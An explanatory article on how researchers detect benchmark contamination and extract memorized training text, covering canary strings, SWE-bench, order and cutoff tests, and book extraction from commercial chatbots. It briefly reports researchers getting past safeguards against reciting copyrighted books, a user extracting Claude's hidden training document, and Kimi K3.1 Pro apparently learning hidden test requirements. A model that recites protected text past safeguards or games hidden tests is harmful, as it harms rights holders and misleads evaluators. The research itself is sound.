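OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it left the benchmark out of its reported results.

### Benchmark files or pages about them

Many later benchmarks include the BIG-bench canary string in their own canaries, so that any developer who filters for it also removes their files. Bloggers also put it in posts about AI evaluation. If a model reproduces the string, then, its developer didn't remove every page that contains it, but the model may not have learned any test questions.

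Suppose 80 percent of large models trained on BIG-bench's files can reproduce its canary string, as can 40 percent of those whose developers removed the files but kept other pages containing the string. If a model reproduces the string, the likelihood ratio is then only 2 for the claim that it was trained on the files. The ratio is extremely high for the claim that the string itself was in the training data, as long as search tools were off.

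Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that the company filters out pages by searching for the contents of benchmarks, not for the canary string. In the comments on *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini called this the stronger method because it also catches test questions on pages without the string.

The post argues that Google's method is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't list, and may also miss transcripts of models working through test problems or specialists debating the answer to one question. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, would filter for both the string and the contents, as would the commenter. This seems right, because each filter catches pages the other misses, and the main downside of adding the string filter is losing some harmless posts about evaluation. But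 if Google's filter works roughly as described, Gemini 3 Pro's ability to reproduce the string is weak evidence that it was trained on the questions.

The evidence about GPT-4 base is much better, because someone tested whether it could recall the benchmark's files. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* quotes the result that, of 19 tasks tested, the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including one on simple arithmetic. A blog post that contains only the canary string wouldn't teach a model that code. The 15 failures are only weak evidence that the model didn't train on those tasks, since models forget most of what they train on.

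Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench canary, even though the system card Anthropic published with the model describes a filter that dropped documents containing the string, sometimes along with associated documents. A line break or stray character inside the string could have hidden some copies from an exact search, and the system card reports that unusual formatting let other evaluation documents through. Copies could also have entered in data added after the filter ran. The string alone therefore can't show that Anthropic skipped the filter.

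BIG-bench's canary is the same in every file, so it can't identify which file a model saw. This problem doesn't arise with random marks designed to prove, with a known error rate, that a model was trained on the marked data.

### ARC's colour code

A detail can work like a canary even if nobody planted it. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. The files store each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. In *ARC Prize 2025*, the benchmark's organizers reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had written "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Their prompts contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

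Those are the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6. A model that assigned ten colours to ten digits at random would get both right about once in 90 tries, and all ten right about once in 3.6 million. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in what the model learned. This is very likely true, but the puzzle files don't contain the colours, so the model must have learned them from something else, such as code that draws the grids, or papers and posts about the puzzles.

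Training on ARC's public puzzles wouldn't break any rule either, since the organizers publish a training set so that solvers can learn the format. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public data of ARC-AGI-1, the older version. State-of-the-art scores come from unpublished puzzles, and the colour code is no evidence that any of those leaked. Chollet and colleagues worry instead that the public and private puzzles are so alike that practice on one set raises scores on the other. They can't say by how much, or whether developers are doing it deliberately.

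### Completing a benchmark item

In a completion test, such as the one on GPT-4 base, an investigator gives a model the first part of a benchmark item and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. The first part of a question often limits what can follow, so a model may complete an item it has never seen, and the investigator needs new items in the same style as controls. If a model completes 30 of 100 benchmark items and 3 of 100 new ones, a completion has a likelihood ratio of about 10.

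The most prominent recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem is a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, paired with the human programmers' fix. A model must write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

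Many of the benchmark's tests are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the problem description never mentions. The flawed problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so if nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it would be around 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

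The other reason is contamination, which the flawed tests helped to reveal. If a model passes a test that requires a name the task never mentions, it probably got the name from somewhere else. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning described that parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of the web framework Django.

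OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each problem, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the fix and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details. OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and concluded that all three had been trained on some of the problems and solutions.

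That is probably right, but the published examples differ a lot in strength:

- GPT-5.2 recalled that a login function should stop early if the username or the password is missing. The prompt had already mentioned the username, so only the password was new.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a two-line comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. But the fix deleted that comment, so the model could have learned it from any earlier copy of Astropy without ever seeing the fix.
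- Gemini 3 Flash got nothing but the task's identifier and produced details of the description, the corrected pattern for valid usernames, and the line numbers of the change.

The Gemini example is the most impressive, but the identifier contains the project's name and a number from its public GitHub history, so the model could have learned it from GitHub without ever seeing a benchmark file. The source makes no difference to the score, since a model that has memorized the fix doesn't have to work it out, but it matters a great deal for inferring what data a developer collected. Almost every developer trains on popular open-source projects, so we learn little from these examples about a particular developer's data.

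OpenAI used a second judge to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answers, and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. A control would have helped here too. OpenAI could have run the same interrogation on fixes written after each model's training ended and counted how often the judge classified the result as strong contamination, but it gives no such figure.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding contamination there to be rarer and milder. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because of problems with the tests, not contamination, and estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

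### The order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) describes a test that does not require finding comparison items. In many benchmarks the order of the questions has no meaning, so a model that was not trained on the file should not favor the published order. A model that was trained on it may have learned that order.

The investigator joins the questions into one long text in their published order and computes its probability under the model, then does the same for n shuffled versions. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 versions. The formula for p is therefore the same as for control texts, with the shuffled versions as the controls.

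If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than all 999 shuffles, p is 0.001. Shuffles are also much better controls than separate texts, because they have the same questions, topics and dates as the original, so none of these can explain a difference in probability. However, the test needs token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't return. It also works only for whole files, because a single question has no order to shuffle.

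*MEGAVERSE* (2023), a comparison of models across many languages, applied the test to open models with about 7 billion parameters and counted results below 0.001 as contamination. Every model except the base version of Gemma showed contamination. For the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, the flagged datasets included PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQUAD and XRISAWOZ. Since instruction-tuned Gemma is built from the base version, the result suggests that its contamination occurred during post-training.

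Another possible explanation is that the shuffling separated questions or turns that belong together. The test assumes that the published order is arbitrary, but XQUAD has several questions about each passage, and XRISAWOZ consists of dialogues. Separating related items would make the published order easier to predict even for a model that had never seen it. The clean result for base Gemma is some evidence against this explanation. Researchers could settle the matter by shuffling whole passages and dialogues while keeping the order within each one.

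A model's output can also reveal the order of a file without any statistics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions with their options and correct answers. After one question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it wrote the next 15 in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched completely. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

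None of these questions was in the prompt, which removes the main objection to completion tests. Their order is also evidence, because a model could learn the questions from blog posts that each discuss one, but not which question comes next in the file. ERNIE must therefore have trained on the test file or on a copy that kept its order.

The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, all its options and the reference answer:

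| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (pronoun puzzles) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

Even a strict rule can produce false positives, as in the WinoGrande row. The benchmark consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one twin in the prompt can often write the other. All four models appear to leak it at about the same rate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* rightly discounts these matches. Because of such false positives, the test needs to compare the suspect model with models that are probably clean.

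### How much the leaked items add to a score

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also recomputes each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong. DeepSeek and Hy3 lose only 1.5 and 1.3 points. MiMo falls from 80.01 to 75.03, and ERNIE from 85.17 to 68.55, which takes it from first place to last.

This greatly overstates what ERNIE gained from the leak, because it also takes away credit for questions the model could have solved without it. A fairer comparison, which the published figures allow, is between ERNIE's accuracy on the items it recited and on the rest. On OpenBookQA, it recited 85.4 percent of the items. Its corrected score of 14.20 percent comes from the other 14.6 percent, so its accuracy on those was about 97 percent, compared with about 99 percent on the recited items. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives about 86 percent and 92 percent. On HumanEval, ERNIE solved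 all six problems it had not recited.

So the corrected score is a lower bound, and the change in ranking doesn't show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. The comparison is also flawed because ERNIE may have trained on the other items but failed to recite them, and training on some items might help with the rest. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) investigates whether training on duplicates of some items improves a model's performance on others from the same benchmark.

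When training data is public, researchers can check which test items it contains. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, notes that OLMo-2-1B scores 4.3 points higher on test items that have an exact match in its training data. Some of that gap may exist because often-copied questions are easier. *Gaperon* also found that some filters for high-quality text increase the share of leaked test items in the data, so a developer could contaminate its data while trying to improve it. These filters may give high scores to well-edited questions and answers.

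### Before and after the cutoff

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training data ended. Comparing its scores on older and newer questions therefore tests for contamination using only the model's answers. Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the engineer Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. If the two groups had been equally hard for it, the chance of all ten successes falling on the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. Researchers who later used the training cutoffs of GPT models as a natural experiment also found significant trends on Codeforces and on Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles.

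This test assumes that the earlier and later problems are equally hard, but contest organizers may set harder problems each year, and the style of the problems changes. Comparing two models with different cutoffs is a better test. Suppose one model's data ends in January 2024 and another's in January 2025. If both start to do worse on problems from early 2024, those problems are probably harder. If each does worse only after its own cutoff, memorization is the more likely explanation. The comparison still can't identify a particular leaked question or show whether a model saw the original problem or somebody's solution.

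When there are too few new questions, researchers can alter old ones. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from another programming benchmark, DeepSWE. In *Benchleaking*'s tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8 percent on the original tasks and 62.5 percent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8 and 68.0 percent. *Benchleaking* suggests that the models had overfitted to the familiar tasks. But the altered tasks may simply be harder, which would also fit the similar drops in two models from different companies. Testing programmers who had seen neither version could show how much harder the altered tasks are.

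Anthropic got the opposite result with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it chose not to make generally available. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the model's system card, reports that the training data contained most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. The model nevertheless scored 83.2 percent on the original questions and 85.1 percent on altered versions. If the two versions are equally hard, memorization added very little to the original score. Contamination and score inflation therefore need separate evidence.

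### How rewording and later training hide contamination

Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4.5 show why reworded text is hard to remove. One filter dropped documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark, so a blog post about a single question would pass. Another split texts into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens and dropped any document that shared more than 40 percent of them with a benchmark. A copy with every twentieth token changed would share none of these sequences, so it would pass too.

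Some reworded questions did get through. Anthropic gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Claude Opus 4.5's working ended with 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model gave the sum as 237, the official answer. That answer doesn't follow from the working, so the model must have memorized it. Anthropic searched the data and found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 99.79 percent on the 2025 competition, and the company warned that contamination might have inflated this score.

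A completion test would probably have missed this leak, because a model trained on a paraphrase may know the answer without being able to complete the question in its original wording. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) examines translation, which has the same effect. According to its review of earlier work, small changes in wording can also change the results of contamination tests.

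The ordering test can still work after some rewording, because a paraphrased file may keep its questions in the original order. It fails if the developer shuffles the examples before training, or if the questions came from separate web pages. Rewording affects the cutoff test least, since a remembered answer raises the score on old questions however the model learned it. But the cutoff test fails if the "new" questions are close variants of old ones, because the model then has an advantage on both.

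Post-training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing documents, so a chat model may fail a completion test that its base model would pass. It can also expose a model to test items that were not in its pretraining data, so investigators should test both versions if they can. If post-training includes material newer than the stated cutoff, questions that look safe in a cutoff test may be contaminated.

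Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, may have learned the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, during post-training. *Benchleaking* used an automatic judge to check whether the model stated a requirement from the hidden tests that was in neither its instructions nor anything it had read while working. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 1 of 63. When the researchers had the models list their instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated such a requirement on 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 on 6 of 66.

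One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is fairly weak evidence by itself, because music textbooks give standard ranges for each voice. The comparison with Kimi K3 is better evidence. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also ran a more telling experiment. They edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule.

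This still wouldn't prove that the training data contained the text of the tests. Developers often have a model practise tasks and reward it when its work passes the tests. With enough attempts, a model might learn what passes a hidden test without reading it. The score would be just as misleading, but a search of the training text for the test file would find nothing.

### Reports of overlap from developers

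Developers can avoid most of this guesswork because they can search their own data. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data and published the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It found that four benchmarks drawn from Wikipedia and one from children's books were almost entirely in the data, so it reported no scores for them. It also found 132 Winograd schemas, a type of pronoun puzzle, and marked its result on another benchmark with an asterisk. Scores on cleaned versions of the tests suggested either that the search had flagged too much or that contamination had little effect.

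OpenAI disclosed that it had deliberately added part of the training sets of MATH and GSM8K to GPT-4's training data. These sets contain practice questions published alongside the test, and OpenAI checked that the GSM8K test questions were not in the data. An outsider who noticed that GPT-4 was suspiciously good at such problems would have struggled to tell whether it had trained on the practice questions or on leaked test questions.

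Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, out of its reporting on Claude Mythos Preview because a large share of the images were on textbook and homework sites in the model's training data and Anthropic couldn't easily make equally hard replacements. For SWE-bench, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the system card, a Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the official one and rated how likely it was to be memorized, from 0 to 1. Readers can then see how the pass rate changes as they exclude more of the suspicious answers.

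*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for decontamination reports and adjusted scores to become standard practice. These reports need to state their matching rule, because it can change the result considerably. For example, ERNIE recited 5.5 percent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test unrelated to the ARC puzzles, but recited the options and answers as well for only 2.7 percent. Reports should also give separate scores for the overlapping items and the rest, as the GPT-3 paper did for its cleaned benchmarks, because the percentage of overlap doesn't show how much the model benefited.

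One objection is that developers would be reporting on themselves. A company could choose a narrow matching rule, or search only its pretraining data, and nobody outside could tell. Outsiders can partly check the report if it lists individual items. If a model writes out a question that its developer listed as absent, along with the options and the answer, the report is very probably wrong. The report could still be wrong if the model fails to do this.

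## Extracting training text and images from models

A completion test checks whether a model can finish a benchmark question. The same approach works on novels, news articles and photographs, where the aim is usually to extract as much of the work as possible. The evidence is easy to check because anyone can compare the output with the original.

The Laboratorium (2024), the blog of law professor James Grimmelmann, uses "extraction" only when the user sets out to get a copy, and "regurgitation" when the model produces one regardless of what the user wanted. The difference may affect who is to blame, but both kinds of copy are equally good evidence of what the model was trained on.

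### Measuring a match

Researchers measure extraction by the length of the match, the share of a work recovered, or the probability that the model produces a given passage.

The usual test of length takes 100 tokens from a text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it writes the other 50 exactly. Suppose a model that had never seen the passage would give each of its tokens a probability of 0.5 on average. The probability of the whole continuation is then

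0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁵

A model that had memorized the passage might give each token a probability of 0.99, which makes the whole continuation about 61 percent likely. The match is then roughly 700 trillion times more probable if the model has memorized the passage than if it hasn't.

The result depends heavily on the average probability per token. If the text is a standard legal clause, a model might give each token a probability of 0.95 without having memorized that particular copy. A 50-token continuation would then have a probability of about 8 percent, and the likelihood ratio would be only about 8. Fifty tokens is therefore a good minimum for ordinary prose but not for boilerplate.

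In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B, Cooper and colleagues also tested 50-token endings. The model completed 0.74 percent of the passages from its training data. It completed only one of 5,000 comparison passages, and that one turned out to be in the training data. That leaves no false matches, so by the rule of three, the false positive rate is below about 0.06 percent. The likelihood ratio is therefore probably at least 12, compared with about 4 for ten-token endings. The ratio may be far higher, but showing that would take more comparison passages.

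Short matches are especially weak evidence if the investigator searches for a prompt that produces them. One published method counts a quotation as memorized if some prompt shorter than the quotation makes the model output it. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B output a well-known line by hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then got the same model to output a line of similar length that basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

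The share of a work recovered is better evidence that the model was trained on the whole document than a single match is, but it is easy to inflate by adding up short matches. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) tested 81 books on three models that its researchers had trained further, and reported recovering up to 85 to 90 percent of a book. Cooper, who also worked on a competing study of books, objects that the measure counts matches of only five words, pooled from 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts were detailed summaries of the same excerpts, so they supplied many of the names and phrases counted as recovered.

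The study's own figures support this objection. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the model had memorized 20 to 51 percent of the book by this measure, although no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. GPT-4o also scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale* after further training on invented stories, a result that *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* treats as close to zero. Running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training would show how much of the reported coverage is spurious. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which reach about 460 words, are real extraction.

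The third measure, probability, avoids a weakness of yes-or-no tests. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues point out in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that the usual test queries the model only once. A passage the model would produce once in ten attempts can therefore fail, just like one it would never produce. By the rule of three, a passage with a probability of 0.001 per attempt has about a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 attempts. An investigator needs token probabilities to calculate the probability directly. Without them, the investigator has to estimate it by running the same prompt many times.

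### From GPT-2 to image generators

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, a large language model. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 suspicious samples, and confirmed that 604 contained memorized training text, in some cases including people's names and contact details. The model could not have copied this text from the prompts, which contained little or none of it. In *privacy copyright and generative models*, Carlini calls the probability of such matches arising by chance "astronomically low".

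Two years later, Carlini and another group extracted pictures from image generators. A generated picture almost never matches the original pixel for pixel, so they counted it as a copy if the difference between the two was below a strict limit. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in total. If many of the images for one caption were nearly identical, the model had probably memorized a picture. An automatic comparison with the training data confirmed 94 cases, and checking the closest candidates by eye raised the total to 109. That is about one in 3,200 of the pictures tried, even though these were the ones the model was most likely to have memorized.

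Researchers also tried to extract 500 unusual pictures from Google's Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in the training data. The same approach recovered none of 10,000 unusual pictures from Stable Diffusion. Models thus reproduce whole pictures much less often than they reproduce a stock agency's watermark, which requires only partial memorization.

### Thirteen books and four commercial models

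Companies have since added safeguards meant to stop their chatbots from reciting copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether extraction still worked by trying to recover thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Eleven of the books are in copyright in the United States, while *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are in the public domain. The sample leans strongly towards famous books because most were chosen from those that Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorized, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025).

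The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025 and had two stages. The researchers first gave a model part of a book's opening, typically from its first sentence or two, and asked for the rest. If the reply included an unbroken run of at least 60 percent of the missing words, they moved to the second stage, in which they repeatedly asked the model to continue but gave it no more of the book's text. They had to overcome safeguards in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 before the first stage worked, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request.

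A program then searched for runs of words that appeared in both the output and the book. It joined runs separated by no more than two words and discarded any result shorter than 20 words. Then it joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded any result shorter than 100 words. It counted only matching words that came in the same order as in the book. A hundred words is about 130 tokens, and at an average probability of 0.5 per token, the chance of generating that exact sequence would be about 10⁻³⁹.

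The percentages below are the number of matching words divided by the length of the book:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
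| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |

GPT-4.1 failed the first stage for *The Da Vinci Code* and *Catch-22*, and the researchers did not run the second stage for *The Great Gatsby*. No model passed the first stage for the thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War*. For the first Harry Potter novel, the study's main text gives slightly higher figures than its detailed word counts support, including 95.8 percent for Claude.

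Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four books almost in full. Its version of the first Harry Potter novel had 78,422 words, and all but 2,421 of them matched the original. Its output for *The Hobbit* had 167,153 words, considerably more than the book contains, and only 40 percent of them matched. A reader without a copy of the book would struggle to tell which parts were Tolkien's.

The table doesn't rank the models by how much they memorized. The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly report a single run for each book. Gemini's results varied a lot across nine settings. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low percentages reflect its refusals more than its memory. The researchers recovered more text when they started again from the opening of each chapter.

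As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the first stage, as one would expect, but a single book is a small control. Because the test stopped there, it also didn't measure how often the matching program would find long "matches" in many pages written by a model that had never seen the book.

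The failed runs are better evidence on that point. Grok 3 wrote 26,454 words after the opening of *Beloved* and 25,965 after the opening of *The Da Vinci Code*, and the program counted none of them. The researchers also found that uncounted text often kept a book's characters and plot. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a fight scene with the right characters from *A Game of Thrones* but in its own words. Pages of imitation therefore don't seem to produce a high score, though they might if the program counted five-word matches.

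The results show that the training data of all four models contained long stretches of the first Harry Potter novel. The longest near-verbatim block was 9,070 words from Gemini, 6,658 from Claude and 821 from GPT-4.1. Claude reproduced four books almost completely, and Ahmed and colleagues claim that the training data contained the whole of each. For the other books, they claim only that it contained the passages they recovered.

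This kind of evidence can be expensive to gather. The Harry Potter run cost about $120 with Claude, but only $2.44 with Gemini. The researchers told the companies about their findings in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, when the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to the safeguards on current ones, but it remains good evidence of the training data the companies had used by early 2025.

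### Claude's "soul document"

An investigator who extracts text from a published book can compare the output with the original. In November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss extracted a document that only Anthropic had, so he had to judge from the output alone whether it was real.

*Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) quotes Weiss's account of trying to extract Claude Opus 4.5's hidden system prompt on the day Anthropic released the model. Weiss was used to models inventing parts of such prompts, as they often do, but several replies included a section called "soul_overview", which sounded unusually specific. Weiss regenerated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one missing parenthetical remark.

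Chatbots normally choose tokens partly at random, so an invented passage should change from one attempt to the next. Suppose a passage has 500 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 90 percent, which is very high for invented prose. The chance of getting the same 500 tokens again would be about 10⁻²³. If the model had memorized the text and gave each token a probability of 99.99 percent, the chance would be about 95 percent. Ten nearly identical replies are therefore strong evidence that the model didn't invent the text, provided it was choosing tokens at random.

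Consistent outputs don't show that the text came from training, because a model can copy a document in its system prompt just as consistently. To rule this out, an investigator can leave the system prompt empty in the developer interface. If the same text still appears, it probably comes from the weights.

Weiss assembled the full document in stages. At each stage, Weiss had the model continue the same fragment several times, kept the wording that enough runs agreed on, and used it as the starting point for the next stage. The finished text, about 14,000 tokens long, describes Anthropic's mission and the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Checking for agreement between runs removes random errors, but not errors the model makes every time.

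In early December, Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had been working on the document, confirmed that it was real and wrote that "we did train Claude on it, including in SL" (supervised learning, or training on example text). She said the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful". Anthropic's staff had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", and the model had learned the name too.

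Anthropic published a later version in January 2026 as Claude's constitution. It is much longer than the extracted text, but both say that Anthropic occupies a "peculiar position" and call its decision to build powerful AI a "calculated bet". Both also tell Claude to put safety first when it conflicts with being helpful. Checking the extraction word for word would require the version Anthropic used in training, because Anthropic kept revising the document before publishing it. Where the published and extracted texts differ, the model may have made a mistake or Anthropic may have rewritten the sentence.

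The soul document also shows that extraction can sometimes identify a source. Before Weiss posted it, there were no known copies on the web, so Anthropic was by far the most likely source. Many public copies of the constitution now exist, so if a new model from another company recited it, the model's training data would most likely have included one of them.

### Near-duplicates and different editions

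Most texts are hard to trace because they have too many possible sources. Liu and colleagues showed this in the experiment where a retrained model completed up to 40 percent of the sequences whose exact copies they had deleted. For the main test, they trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages and found 151,598 sequences that it could complete. After deleting and retraining, they picked a few of the sequences the model could still complete at random, and found near-duplicates of every one in the original data.

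*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that the text the model could complete included many software licences and other boilerplate. People copy this text with small changes, such as a different year or name, so deleting one version leaves many others in the data.

Liu and colleagues then deliberately produced the same effect. They took recent texts, including a news article and a company blog post, and created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. In one version, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no two neighbouring tokens from the original stayed together. After further training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the texts verbatim, although a search of its training data for the original text would have found nothing.

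A developer's statement that a text "was not in the data" may therefore be true under its own matching rule and still be misleading. Such cases do not show that extraction is unreliable. Cooper and colleagues argue that training on a near-duplicate should count as training on the text, since the model has seen its content. This seems right for most copyright and privacy disputes. The exact string matters mainly when an investigator wants to know which copy the developer used.

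Quotations in reviews and fan pages probably don't explain long extracts. Scattered quotations from Harry Potter are unlikely to teach a model to produce more than 6,000 words in the right order, so the training data almost certainly included a full copy of the novel, or at least whole chapters.

But extracting a book does not show which copy the model was trained on. Of the four books that Claude reproduced, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby* are freely available in the United States. *1984* is still in copyright there but not in Britain or Australia, so the full text has long been available on legal websites. Extracting *1984* is therefore no evidence that a developer used a pirate library. That inference is more plausible for Harry Potter, but the publisher also sells the ebook, and a developer can buy and scan a printed copy.

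Small differences between editions can narrow down the source, as the American spelling in Llama's version of Harry Potter did. The book study removed many of these clues on purpose. Before comparing texts, the researchers standardized quotation marks and dashes, put everything in lower case, and deleted the underscores that mark italics in Books3, the pirated collection that was the source of their reference copies. This makes sense when measuring how much of a book a model has memorized, since punctuation shouldn't hide a match. An investigator who wants to identify the copy should compare the unprocessed output with several editions. Misprints and missing lines are the best clues, because a developer's routine text cleaning probably wouldn't remove them.

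### Memorization as a matter of probability

Lemley and Cooper describe memorization in terms of the probabilities a model gives to possible continuations of a text. Most text has many plausible continuations, but when a model has memorized a text, one continuation is far more probable than the rest, much as a weighted die might land on 3 in 95 percent of throws.

The beginning of the first Harry Potter novel is an extreme case of memorization. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", Llama 3.1 70B assigns a very high probability to the correct next token at each step, so a program that always picks the most probable token writes the novel's text every time. A program that instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities may produce the novel's text on one run and something else on another, even though what the model has memorized is the same.

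This makes it hard to say whether a model is a "copy" of a book, and courts in Germany and Britain have disagreed on the question. Lemley and Cooper think American courts will most likely take a functional approach under current law, treating a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI copyright cases but was not working for any clients as of July 2026.

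A test that counts only easily extracted text would miss most of what some models have memorized. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. After they removed quotations from older works, no passage in the newer book had a probability above 10⁻²¹, which averages about 38 percent per token. Passages covering 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded that threshold, so by this standard the model had memorized them.

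Hardly anyone would see most of those stretches in an output. Only 12.3 percent of the book has at least a 95 percent chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts, which Cooper and colleagues give as an example of a realistic number. To reach that 95 percent chance, a stretch needs a probability of about 3 in 100,000 on each attempt, or an average of about 81 percent per token.

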